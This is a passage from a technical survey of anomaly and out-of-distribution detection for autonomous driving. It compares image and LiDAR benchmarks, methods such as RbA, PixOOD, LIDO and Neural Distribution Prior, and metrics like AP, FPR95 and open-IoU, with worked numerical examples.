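*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a synthetic dataset. An image generator takes the label map of a street and creates a new street with the same layout, in the weather described by a text prompt. Another network proposes boxes on the drivable area, with larger boxes closer to the camera, and a generator fills them with objects such as a dog or a sofa. This produced 10,230 training images. The 1,200 test images were hand-picked from the same set, so anyone who trains on the full set has to remove them first.

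| Dataset | Images for testing | Kinds of anomaly | Anomalous pixels | Share of pixels that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, without known classes | 1,043 | 7 | 0.12% | 15% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 375 | 7 | 0.23% | 81% |
| BDD-Anomaly | 810 | 3 | 0.83% | 82% |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | 21 | 9.85% | – |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 | 13.83% | 96% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 31 | 0.12% | 39% |
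| ClimaOoD | 1,200 | 93 | 2.37% | – |

The boundary between known and unknown objects is blurred in all of these datasets. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with the series car, van and rickshaw. They also point out that objects in the "void" regions of Cityscapes are not strictly new to a network, since they appear in its training images. Caravans and trailers, which the Cityscapes benchmark leaves out, are examples. RoadObstacle21 avoids the question by counting any object on the road as an obstacle, known or unknown. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds that all of RoadObstacle21's obstacles would count as anomalies under the Cityscapes classes.

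### Resynthesis and standardised logits

Some early methods designed for street scenes detect unknown objects by regenerating the image and comparing it with the original. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and an image generator then produces a street scene from the label map alone. If the network has labelled a shopping cart "person", the generator draws a person there, and the difference from the original image reveals the cart. Known objects also look different, because a label map doesn't record details such as a car's colour, so the comparison has to tolerate such changes.

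The first version reached an AP of 37.7% on RoadObstacle21. SynBoost, which adds the network's own uncertainty to the comparison, reached 71.3%. Two later methods focus on the road. JSRNet learns only what road surfaces look like and flags whatever it cannot reconstruct as road. Its AP was 74.2% on Lost and Found but 28.1% on RoadObstacle21, where the surfaces and weather vary more. DaCUP also tries to fill in each flagged area from its surroundings and removes the flag if this works, which raised the AP on RoadObstacle21 to 81.5%. Shoeb and colleagues consider methods of this type hard to run in real time because every image passes through several stages.

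Standardised logits are much cheaper. The largest logit is typically higher for some classes than for others, so a single threshold treats the classes unequally. The method therefore takes the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the largest logit over all training pixels that the network assigns to class $c$, and scores a new pixel of that class by

$$s = -\frac{\max_k z_k - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}.$$

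Suppose the largest logit averages 12 for pixels labelled "road", with a standard deviation of 1, and 7 for pixels labelled "pole", with a standard deviation of 2. Each pixel's score is the number of standard deviations its largest logit falls below the average for its label. An ordinary pole pixel with a logit of 7 scores 0, while a pixel of a cardboard box that the network labels "road" with a logit of 9 scores 3. Ranked by raw logits, the pole pixel would seem more anomalous than the box pixel. A second step smooths the scores at the borders between objects.

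*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) reports that standardising the largest logit raised its AP from 18.8% to 36.6% on the public images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found. On RoadAnomaly, the gain was little more than one point. On RoadObstacle21, the standardised logit has an AP of 3.4%, lower than that of the plain softmax score. The means and standard deviations used for standardising come from Cityscapes and probably fit other cameras and road surfaces badly.

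### Foreign objects as training outliers

To apply outlier exposure to street scenes, researchers cut objects out of general photo collections, mostly COCO, paste them into Cityscapes images and use the pasted pixels as example outliers.

Pasting COCO objects into training images can greatly improve the detection of unknown objects. Shoeb and colleagues trained the same network with and without pasted objects, using the entropy of its output as the anomaly score. With them, AP rose from 42.7% to 81.5% on RoadObstacle21 and from 36.9% to 85.4% on Lost and Found, but mean IoU on the known classes fell by about two points. Shoeb and colleagues call such losses highly undesirable because a car meets known objects far more often than unknown ones.

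A network can also learn to recognize pasted objects rather than unknown ones. PEBAL, an energy-based method trained with pasted objects, has an AP of 92.1% on the public images of Fishyscapes Static, where the test objects are also pasted. Its AP is 58.8% on the public images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which contain real objects, and 5.0% on RoadObstacle21. The RoadObstacle21 score may be lower partly because of night and snow. All twelve kinds of object in Static also occur in COCO, so a network trained with COCO outliers may already have seen every kind of "unknown" object in the test. Shoeb and colleagues left Static out of their comparison for a similar reason.

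Researchers have tried to limit both problems. UEM leaves the segmentation network unchanged and adds a separate module for unknown objects, so accuracy on the known classes stays the same. The module computes the ratio between how likely a pixel's features are under the example outliers and how likely they are under the known classes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) also estimate how uncertain this ratio is, because the example outliers never quite match the real ones.

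Training on more realistic outliers also helps. Liu, Li and colleagues trained four methods on *ClimaOoD* and tested each on four other datasets. AP was higher than with the original training in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and the average gain was about three points.

### Masks that every known class rejects

Mask2Former, a general segmentation network, does not classify pixels one at a time. It outputs a fixed number of masks, for example 100, and class probabilities for each mask. If $m_i$ is the degree to which mask $i$ covers a pixel and $p_i(k)$ is the probability that the mask shows class $k$, the pixel's score for that class is

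$$q_k = \sum_i p_i(k)\,m_i.$$

These class scores do not have to add up to one, so a pixel can have a low score for every class. The method RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses this directly:

$$s = -\sum_k \tanh(q_k)$$

The score approaches zero, its maximum, when no known class fits the pixel. If a mask fully covers a car and gives the correct class a probability of 95%, the score is −0.74. For a van that is equally likely to be a car or a truck, two classes have a $q_k$ of 0.5 and the score is −0.92, so the ambiguity that misled the softmax score does not raise this one. For a shopping cart, the best mask might have a value of only 0.3 at the pixel and give its class a probability of 40%, for a score of −0.12.

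RbA reached an AP of 87.9% on RoadObstacle21 when trained without example outliers and 95.1% when trained with them. Mask2Anomaly uses the same architecture but trains it to separate the masks of known objects from those of pasted outliers. A pixel's anomaly score is higher when its highest mask confidence is lower. UNO (2024) adds an output for unknown objects and combines it with the uncertainty about the known classes.

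These methods do not work with networks that lack such masks. RbA and UNO also use a feature extractor with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

### Road layout, CLIP and foundation-model features

Methods published in 2026 add knowledge that a network trained on Cityscapes lacks. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that pasting foreign objects into training images teaches a network to look for unusual textures. A traffic cone or rubbish bin has a familiar texture, and it is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane. They therefore cut background objects out of Cityscapes images, moved them onto the road and discarded implausible results by hand, which left more than 6,000 training images. A small branch added to the frozen segmentation network learns to outline such objects.

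LARAD also trains on pasted COCO objects and on another set of artificial road anomalies. On RoadAnomaly, training with COCO objects alone gave an AP of 89.4%. Adding the second set raised it to 92.1%, and adding the relocated objects raised it to 94.1%. Mu and colleagues also show false alarms on a carriage and on distant mountains. False alarms on the mountains would not lower a method's score on RoadAnomaly21, which excludes them.

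He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, use CLIP to reduce false alarms on sky and vegetation. Their method, VL-Anomaly, trains a Mask2Former network so that its features for a pixel or mask resemble CLIP's text vector for the correct class. It treats a pixel that resembles none of the 19 class names as a possible anomaly. The final score weights the segmentation network's confidence at 70%, this similarity at 20% and CLIP's comparison of the whole image with each class name at 10%. VL-Anomaly, too, needs COCO objects as training outliers.

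Yan and Elger detect unknown objects without further training. One mask of their Mask2Former network always covers the road. They fill in its outline, and any gap in the original mask becomes a candidate object. CLIP then compares each candidate with the 19 class names and with phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road". Candidates that clearly match a known class get a low anomaly score, and the others get a high one. Another part of the method uses four masks that earlier researchers had found to respond to anomalies in this network, so anyone using a different network would have to search for such masks again.

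Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, start from DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model trained without labels. They keep it frozen and train normalising flows on its features. A normalising flow is a reversible network that maps complicated data onto a simple distribution, so it can compute a probability density exactly. For features $z$ at one location, SAFe adds up the densities under all known classes $y$, weighted by how common each class is in the training data:

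$$p(z) = \sum_y p(z \mid y)\,P(y)$$

A low density means an anomaly, so Li and colleagues' objection to density models applies to rare known classes, which have a small $P(y)$.

SAFe then uses SAM3, a general model that outlines objects, to divide the image into segments and averages the score within each. It also prompts SAM3 with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky" and gives the matching areas the lowest score. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, these steps raised AP from 60.4% to 81.3% but raised FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. FPR95 probably rose because some small obstacles end up in the same segment as the road around them.

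| Method | Part that relies on the road | Example outliers in training |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, largest logit, standardised logits | none | no |
| Resynthesis, SynBoost | none | no |
| JSRNet, DaCUP | model of the road surface | no |
| RbA | none | optional |
| Mask2Anomaly, UNO, VL-Anomaly | none | yes |
| LARAD | familiar objects moved onto the road | yes |
| Yan and Elger | outline of the road | no |
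| SAFe | suppression of alarms on road, sky and three other backgrounds | no |

Researchers developed standardised logits for street scenes, but the method would work with any segmentation network. The same is true of RbA and Mask2Anomaly.

### Results in 2026

The table gives the AP and FPR95 values, in percent, reported in the 2026 papers. The figures for Yan and Elger on RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 come from the public validation sets, which contain only 10 and 30 images, respectively.

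| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 | 93.7 / 5.8 | 81.3 / 11.0 |
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 | 94.1 / 4.0 | 77.8 / 11.6 |
| VL-Anomaly | 95.1 / 3.5 | 91.0 / 0.6 | 79.2 / 12.9 | – |
| Yan and Elger | 92.9 / 2.9 | 93.2 / 0.4 | 75.6 / 28.9 | 75.0 / 11.2 |

The two SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets leave little room for improvement. SAFe's AP on RoadObstacle21 is less than half a point above that of RbA from 2023, and UNO still has the lowest FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21, at 2.0%. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images, and its anomalies cover between 0.5% and 40% of an image, so such differences can depend on a few large objects.

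Counting objects instead of pixels changes how the methods rank. Shoeb and colleagues report an F1 score that combines how many obstacles a method finds with how many false regions it outputs. On RoadObstacle21, RbA has the highest AP in their comparison but an F1 of 57%, while UNO has an F1 of 78% with a slightly lower AP. This measure is still lenient, because the benchmark discards predicted regions of fewer than 50 pixels and uses the test labels, which a car does not have, to set each method's threshold.

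Published figures for the same method can differ. For PixOOD, a method from 2024, Mu and colleagues report an average precision (AP) of 96.4% on RoadAnomaly, while Delić and colleagues report 66.4%. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, they report 93.6% and 40.6%, respectively. Mu and colleagues cite a 2026 journal version of the method, while Delić and colleagues cite the original conference paper, which may explain some of the difference.

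These figures don't measure how well a method labels known classes, which is the other half of open-set semantic segmentation. ISSU, a larger benchmark with labels for both known classes and unknown objects, measures both. Its open IoU extends IoU by also counting false alarms and missed unknown objects as errors. When UNO is trained on ISSU's own images, it reaches a mean IoU of 73.7% on still images and an open IoU of 68.4% at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels. When it is trained on Cityscapes instead, its mean IoU is 68.1% and its open IoU is 12.0%. The Cityscapes-trained version flags 93% of familiar pixels as anomalous at that threshold, so hardly any of its correct labels remain usable.

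### Road region and full frame

The Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21 benchmarks score detectors only on the road, so a detector can flag every building and tree without lowering its score. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of these uncounted false alarms.

PixOOD does not need example outliers. It divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, turns each patch into a feature vector. For every known class $c$, PixOOD computes two numbers. One is a logit from a small additional network, and the other is the distance to the nearest of 1,000 prototypes, which are typical feature vectors of that class. From this pair, $z_c$, it calculates a ratio $r$ that is high when the patch fits the class. $F_c$ is the share of the class's training patches with a ratio no higher than that. The anomaly score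 is

$$s = 1 - \max_c F_c\big(r(z_c)\big).$$

If a patch fits "car" about as well as the worst 2% of car patches and fits every other class worse, its score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.98 should therefore flag at most about 2% of patches like those in the training data.

De Martino and colleagues tested PixOOD with small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 on the Lost and Found dataset, evaluating it first on the road area only and then on the whole image.

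| Features | Road region: AP / FPR95 | Full frame: AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.5% / 1.8% | 0.20% / 70.5% |
| DINOv3 | 78.9% / 14.6% | 0.31% / 62.1% |

Random guessing would give an AP of about 0.12%, the share of anomalous pixels. Both tests use the same anomalous pixels, so the threshold for FPR95 is also the same. The road makes up about 15% of the image, so an FPR95 of 70.5% means that the DINOv2 version flags roughly 83% of the pixels outside the road.

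Some of these alarms may be correct. Blum and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both report that the Lost and Found labels cover only the obstacles and the road, although de Martino and colleagues describe the labels as complete. The full-frame test therefore counts everything else as familiar, including objects that have no Cityscapes class. But such objects cannot fill most of a street image, so they explain only a small part of the result.

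Results from other tests are mixed. ISSU has separate tasks for obstacles on the road and for anomalies in the whole scene. On still images, PixOOD trained on Cityscapes has an AP of 92.3% and an FPR95 of 5.1% in the road task, but an AP of 11.4% and an FPR95 of 73.7% in the whole-scene task. However, Delić and colleagues measured an FPR95 of only 8.9% for PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where 81% of the pixels are scored. Even if PixOOD flagged every pixel excluded from scoring, the total would be about 26% of the image, far less than 70%. The smaller feature extractor may have made the full-frame result worse.

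The problem also varies between methods. On the same two ISSU tasks, SAFe's AP falls from 93.8% to 32.1%, while UNO's falls only from 66.3% to 55.5%. RoadObstacle21 also counts only the road region, but RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost & Found count most of the image, so De Martino and colleagues are only partly right that Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan count only the road.

A car could discard alarms outside the road, such as one for a statue behind a fence. But it would have to find the road itself, whereas the benchmarks supply a hand-labelled outline of the road that includes the obstacles. If the car's network mistakes a cart at the edge of the lane for part of the pavement, the filter removes a correct alarm. The filter would also remove an alarm for an animal on the verge that is about to step into the lane. Shoeb and colleagues regard it as an open question whether it is better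 to find the road first and then look for objects on it, or to use a network that detects unknown objects directly.

PixOOD can run fast enough for a car. De Martino and colleagues tested it on the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots, with a target of 25 images a second. With images 640 pixels wide, the original program processed 4.3 images a second and computed its final scores on the main processor. Moving this step to the graphics processor raised the speed to 16 images a second, and then compiling the whole program for the hardware raised it to 75. SAFe needs 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and LARAD processes almost 14 images a second on a high-end graphics card.

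The high speed and the high accuracy come from different tests. The AP of 87.5% applies to images of 2048 × 1024 pixels. An average obstacle in Lost and Found covers 0.08% of the image, or about 41 × 41 pixels at that size. In an image 640 pixels wide, it covers about 13 × 13 pixels, which is smaller than one patch. On railway images with artificial obstacles, evaluated over the whole frame, the DINOv2 version had an AP of 39.5% and an FPR95 of 37.4% at the smaller image size.

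## Unknown objects in LiDAR scans and object detectors

An anomaly segmentation method scores the whole image, but an object detector scores only the boxes that pass its confidence threshold. According to Montoya and colleagues, detectors usually start with around 1,000 candidate boxes, and many designs also remove overlapping duplicates before anomaly scoring.

Suppose a detector classifies a shopping cart as a bicycle with 30% confidence. With a threshold of 50%, it discards the box, so an anomaly score can no longer mark the cart as unknown. If the confidence is 60%, the detector reports a bicycle, and a good anomaly score could still mark it as unknown. A lower threshold would keep more unknown objects, but also more boxes that contain no object.

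CODA, a dataset that Kaican Li and colleagues published in 2022, tests detectors on object-level corner cases from real roads. It has almost 6,000 such objects in 1,500 scenes from the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE. Detectors of that time did very badly on it. Those trained on large driving datasets had a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. This is the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict rules for how well a box must fit. A detector designed to find objects without a class was also unreliable.

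Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* that some of CODA's objects, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in training images. They accept this for open-set tests but not for anomaly segmentation, where the objects should be new to the network.

### Known objects in "unknown" test images

Much of the research on detectors relies on a benchmark introduced with VOS, a method that trains detectors with artificial outliers. The familiar images come from BDD100K or Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes. The unfamiliar images come from the general collections COCO and Open Images. Every box a detector draws on an unfamiliar image counts as an error, on the assumption that these images contain no objects of a known class.

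Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, found that up to 13% of the objects in the unfamiliar test sets belong to known classes. Correctly detecting a car in these images therefore counts as an error, so a better detector is penalised more often.

The familiar images contain the opposite mistake, because some show animals, such as camels or penguins, that belong to none of the detector's classes. Developers use the familiar images to set the anomaly threshold so that it keeps 95% of the detector's boxes. If the detector draws 1,000 boxes, the threshold can reject 50. If 20 of those rejected boxes contain animals that the detector gave a known label, only 30 rejections remain for real known objects, so the threshold is looser than intended and lets more unknown objects pass as known.

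Montoya and colleagues found people in the supposedly unfamiliar images, and dining tables on which only the cutlery, glasses and food had labels. They removed such images by hand and built a cleaner benchmark of 7,767 images. For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, the benchmark separates "near" unknown objects, such as foxes and zebras, which resemble known dogs and horses, from "far" ones. For detectors trained on BDD100K, they call the unknown objects "farther" because everyday photographs look even less like street scenes.

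On average, the methods correctly identified about 14% of the near objects. In the farther images, methods based on the network's outputs correctly identified about 3%, and methods based on its features about 9%. Near objects were easier to find but also more likely to get a known label. AUROC and FPR95 barely reflected the difference. The test images are not road scenes, so the results don't show how often a car would miss a cart on an ordinary street.

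Wu and colleagues try to prevent wrong labels through training. They create images of objects that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them, and fine-tune the detector to treat these objects as background. For a YOLO detector trained on BDD100K, this removed 91% of the false detections on unfamiliar images. A detector that treats a cart as background won't mislabel it as a bicycle, but it also won't draw a box around it, so the method may hide a real obstacle. The car would need another way to detect that the space is occupied, such as LiDAR.

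### Few points on small objects

LiDAR segmentation networks score every measured point, but a small object may have very few points. The scanner used for *DriveOSS* has 128 beams spread over 45 degrees vertically, so neighbouring beams are about a third of a degree apart. At 10 metres, the beams are 6 cm apart, and about five hit a box 30 cm high. At 50 metres, they are 31 cm apart, and perhaps one hits it. Each point has only a position and an intensity, without the colour and fine texture that a camera records.

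In STU, the LiDAR dataset by Nekrasov and colleagues, anomalies average fewer than 50 of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan. Anomalies also tend to appear in familiar surroundings, which can lead a network to give them a known label with high confidence. One network labelled a chair on the road as "other-vehicle".

### Staged, inserted and simulated objects

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited by Nekrasov and colleagues. Yet hours of ordinary driving yield few examples. Only two of their 70 sequences with anomalies were recorded during ordinary driving, including one with a bucket on a highway. They staged the other 68 on quiet, slow roads, with two people watching for traffic, one placing the objects and one driving. If a vehicle approached, they stopped recording and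 removed the object.

The recordings come from a 128-beam LiDAR and eight cameras. Annotators labelled each point as "inlier", "outlier" or "unlabeled", which took about six hours per scene. Scoring ignores the "unlabeled" points, which include those on bins and parking meters. Such objects appear in the training data, but networks are not trained to classify them. The objects on the road had to differ from both these and the known classes. The labels extend to 150 metres, but the benchmark only evaluates points within 50 metres because the main training dataset has no labels beyond that. The benchmark has 19 sequences for validation and 51 for testing.

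Inserting artificial objects into real scans is cheaper. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, place 3D models on roads and other flat surfaces in scans from three driving datasets. They keep only the points that the scanner's beams could hit, remove the parts of the scene that the object would hide, and calculate how strongly each point would reflect the laser. If $\rho$ is the reflectivity of the material, $\theta$ the angle at which the beam meets the surface, measured from the perpendicular, and $d$ the distance, the intensity is

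$$i = \frac{\rho \,\max(0,\cos\theta)}{d^2}.$$

They then adjust it to the average intensity of the scan and add noise. Yan and colleagues argue that insertion cannot fully reproduce the reflections, noise and hidden surfaces of real objects.

AnoVox and SDAC consist entirely of synthetic data for several kinds of sensors, generated with the driving simulator CARLA. Simulation makes large tests practical and safe, but simulated measurements differ from those of real sensors, so a method that performs well in simulation may not perform as well in a real car.

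### Relative energy learning

Anomaly scores taken from image segmentation did poorly on STU. Using the largest logit as the score gave an AP of 0.95%, and RbA, the mask-based score that works well on images, gave 0.81%. An ensemble of three networks reached 5.2%.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the network a second set of logits, one for each known class, as evidence that a point is unknown. With $z^+_k$ for the ordinary logits and $z^-_k$ for the additional ones, the anomaly score is

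$$\Delta E = \ln \frac{\sum_k e^{z^-_k}}{\sum_k e^{z^+_k}}.$$

Suppose a point on a cart has ordinary logits of 2, 0.5 and 0 and additional logits of 3, 1 and 0. The sums of their exponentials are 10.0 and 23.8, so the score, which is the natural log of the second sum divided by the first, is 0.86. A positive score means the evidence for "unknown" is stronger. Unlike the ordinary energy score, this score stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount.

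The network needs examples of unknown objects to learn the additional logits. Pasting in objects from elsewhere is awkward, because the spacing of the points has to match the scanner. The method therefore makes outliers from the road itself. It picks a patch with a radius between 25 and 75 cm, pulls the far side of the patch towards the sensor, and raises each point by a random height of 25 to 75 cm. If the nearest and farthest points are at distances $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$, the farthest moves to

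$$d_{\max}\left(\frac{d_{\min}}{d_{\max}}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The chosen setting, $\gamma=2$, shrinks a patch that extends from 9.5 to 10.5 metres away to about half its depth, whereas $\gamma=1$ would put its near and far edges at the same distance. On the STU validation recordings, training with raised patches gave an AP of 10.7%, compared with 1.5% when the network used unlabelled points as outliers.

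### Neural Distribution Prior

The same team's later method changes both the artificial outliers and the score. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), smooth random noise determines which parts of a road patch rise and by how much, so the outliers have more varied and coherent shapes. The best version of the score is

$$s = W \cdot \ln \frac{\sum_k e^{z^+_k} + \sum_k e^{z^-_k}}{\sum_k e^{z^+_k}} = W\cdot\ln\left(1+e^{\Delta E}\right).$$

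Without the weight $W$, this would rank points exactly as $\Delta E$ does. The weight is there because a scan may have thousands of times more road points than bicycle points, and a network is usually less certain about rare classes. A small module calculates the weight, which is at least 1, by comparing each point's logits with a learned table of typical predictions for each class. With the ordinary energy score, a fixed correction based on how common each class is lowered validation AP from 57% to 24%, while the learned weight raised it to 67%.

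The method also trains on unlabelled points. Many of them belong to bins, parking meters and lamps, and a network can memorise these few shapes instead of learning what makes an object unfamiliar. Training therefore pushes their predicted probability of being unknown only to 90%. On the validation recordings, AP was 67% without the unlabelled points, 74% with the 90% target, and 11% when training treated them the same as the artificial outliers.

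The weight the method is named after accounts for only part of its gain over relative energy learning. Without the weight, the method still reached an AP of 59%, compared with 10.7% for relative energy learning on the same recordings. The two methods' scores then rank points in the same way, so most of the gain probably comes from the new outliers and other changes in training.

### LIDO

Mosco and colleagues use no outliers in training, real or artificial. Their network, LIDO, computes two feature vectors for each point. The first should point in the same direction as the prototype of the correct class, which is an average of correctly classified training points. The second should be long for known objects, so a short vector is a sign of something unknown. Let $q$ be the highest cosine similarity between the first vector and any prototype, $H$ the entropy of the class probabilities, scaled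 to lie between 0 and 1, and $f'$ the second vector. The anomaly score is

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left[(1-q)\,H + \max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lVert f'\rVert^2}{5}\right)\right],$$

except that LIDO first rescales $(1-q)H$ so that its largest value is 1. Without this rescaling, a point on a cart with $q=0.6$, $H=0.5$ and a squared length of 2 would score 0.4. A point on a car with $q=0.95$, $H=0.1$ and a squared length of 6 would score 0.0025.

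The two parts complement each other. On the STU validation recordings, the first alone had an AP of 14.8% and the second 16.7%, while averaging them gave 27.5%. The additional training makes LIDO somewhat worse at classifying known objects. Mean IoU fell from 36.8% to 35.1% on STU and from about 73% to 61% on nuScenes scans with inserted objects. On the nuScenes scans, an ensemble detected the inserted objects better than LIDO, but took 287 milliseconds per scan, compared with 38 for LIDO.

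The table compares results on the STU test recordings. "Objects found" is the share of anomalous objects that a method outlines with an IoU above 50%.

| Method | Outliers in training | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | none | 84.5% | 81.5% | 0.95% | 26.1% |
| RbA | none | 66.4% | 100% | 0.81% | 24.0% |
| Ensemble of three | none | 86.7% | 58.1% | 5.2% | 16.8% |
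| LIDO | none | 93.7% | 34.3% | 15.0% | – |
| Relative energy learning | raised road patches | 96.3% | 21.7% | 10.2% | 34.0% |
| Neural Distribution Prior | noise-shaped road patches, unlabelled points | 99.3% | 3.3% | 61.3% | 25.6% |

Li, Xiang and colleagues describe the AP of Neural Distribution Prior as more than ten times the previous best. That is true relative to the ensemble, but the AP is about six times that of their own earlier method and four times LIDO's. The training data also differ. LIDO was trained only on SemanticKITTI, whose scanner has 64 beams, while relative energy learning also used scans from a 128-beam scanner, including one STU sequence.

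Neural Distribution Prior still outlines only about a quarter of the objects well enough, no more than the largest logit does. It does better at the object level because it outputs far fewer false regions. As in images, large objects dominate the point-level results.

### Closed-set, anomaly and open-set tests on the same scenes

STU's labels for its anomaly scenes don't distinguish between known classes, so they can't be used to check whether a detector's anomaly predictions degrade the segmentation of those classes. Yan and colleagues built *DriveOSS* to test this. It has 12,661 LiDAR scans in 52 sequences, with images from six cameras for each scan, recorded by day and night and in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather. The 19 sequences for training and closed-set validation contain only known classes. The other 33, from different places, also contain unknown objects such as ladders,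 office chairs and shopping carts, some already there and others placed by the team. Every scene has labels for the same 19 known classes, which follow SemanticKITTI.

The labelling rule counts an object without a class as an outlier only if it is on or right beside the road, a parking area or the kerb, as a cart in the lane would be. Permanent objects farther away, such as benches and bus shelters, are excluded from scoring, and a statue behind a fence probably would be too.

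In the closed-set test, networks classify the known points, and the evaluation ignores the unknown ones. In the anomaly test, networks only rank points by anomaly score. In the open-set test, points with an anomaly score above the threshold are labelled "outlier", and the rest keep their known-class label. The threshold detects 95% of the anomalous points in the validation recordings.

Open-IoU measures the result for each known class $k$:

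$$\text{open-IoU}_k=\frac{TP_k}{TP_k+FP_k+FN_k}$$

The formula is the same as for ordinary IoU, but it also counts errors involving unknown objects. A car point flagged as an outlier is a false negative for "car", and a cart point labelled "car" is a false positive.

Suppose a scan has 100 car points. The network labels 90 of them "car" and 10 "truck", and it also labels 10 truck points "car". The closed-set IoU for "car" is 90/(90+10+10), or 82%. The scan also contains a cart with 20 points, all labelled "car". The anomaly score flags 15 of the cart points, but also 30 of the 90 correctly labelled car points. For "car", that leaves 60 true positives, 40 false negatives and 15 false positives, so the open-IoU is 60/115, or 52%. The outlier class has 15 correctly flagged points, 30 wrongly flagged points and 5 missed points, so its IoU is 15/50, or 30%.

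If the system had flagged nothing, open-IoU for "car" would have been 90/(90+10+30), or 69%. That is higher than with the alarms, even though the system would have classified the whole cart as a car. Yan and colleagues therefore report the outlier IoU separately from the mean open-IoU of the known classes.

The next table shows some of their results on the test recordings. P3Former, LCPS and Mask4Former3D are LiDAR segmentation networks, and the anomaly score follows each name.

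| Network and score | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Closed-set mean IoU | Mean open-IoU | Outlier IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 91.70% | 32.66% | 4.44% | 40.99% | 22.98% | 1.07% |
| P3Former, RbA | 89.80% | 45.94% | 3.53% | 29.58% | 8.36% | 0.51% |
| LCPS, entropy | 79.76% | 46.95% | 1.38% | 33.75% | 20.75% | 0.61% |
| LCPS with camera, entropy | 78.67% | 54.44% | 1.59% | 34.00% | 17.41% | 0.57% |
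| Mask4Former3D, RbA | 67.91% | 100% | 12.57% | 31.11% | 9.58% | 0.32% |
| Mask4Former3D with camera, RbA | 45.43% | 100% | 5.79% | 28.46% | 11.27% | 0.21% |

LIDO classifies known points best, has the highest AUROC and gives the best open-set output. But false alarms and missed unknown objects lower its IoU on the known classes by 18 percentage points, and very few of the points it marks as outliers belong to unknown objects.

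### Why good ranking gave poor labels

Most of the discrepancy arises because unknown points are so rare. Suppose a scan has 100,000 evaluated points, of which 350 are anomalous, roughly the share in *DriveOSS*. At an FPR95 of 32.66%, a threshold that detects 95% of the anomalous points correctly flags 333 of them and wrongly flags about 32,500 known points. The outlier IoU is then 333 divided by the sum of 350 and 32,500, or 1.0%, close to LIDO's result. An outlier IoU of 50% at the same recall would require an FPR95 of about 0.3%.

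LIDO can still have an AUROC of 91.70% because AUROC averages over every threshold, and LIDO ranks well mostly at thresholds that catch fewer anomalies. Neural Distribution Prior is not among the methods tested on *DriveOSS*. If it kept its FPR95 of 3.3% there, the same calculation would give an outlier IoU of about 9%. A lower recall target would reduce the false alarms but miss more of each object.

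The effect of false alarms also depends on which points they fall on. Between the closed-set and open-set tests, LIDO's IoU falls only from 97% to 94% for buildings, but from 68% to 39% for cars, from 59% to 17% for cyclists, and from 70% to 0.2% for traffic signs. Mean open-IoU gives every class the same weight, so losing a small class lowers the score as much as losing all the buildings.

AUROC and FPR95 do not show whether false alarms fall on road surface or on traffic. P3Former with RbA and LCPS with entropy show how much this can matter. Their FPR95 is almost the same, and P3Former's AUROC is ten points higher. But P3Former's open-IoU is only 2% for cars and 0.1% for vegetation, compared with 41% and 55% for LCPS, and LCPS has more than twice the mean open-IoU.

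Mask4Former3D with RbA flags almost everything at the 95% target, so its AP, the highest in the comparison, does not help its open-set output.

As with image classifiers, a score that works with one network may fail with another. The softmax score has an AUROC of 79% with Mask4Former3D but 26% with P3Former. An AUROC far below 50% means that P3Former usually assigns higher confidence to unknown objects than to known ones. RbA works well with P3Former but does little better than guessing with LCPS.

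### Adding cameras

Combining LiDAR with a camera can add colour and texture for objects that have only a few LiDAR points. On the closed-set validation scenes, this raised the mean IoU of LCPS by 2 points and that of Mask4Former3D by 13. On the test recordings with unknown objects, LCPS gained only 0.25 points on the known classes, and Mask4Former3D lost almost 3.

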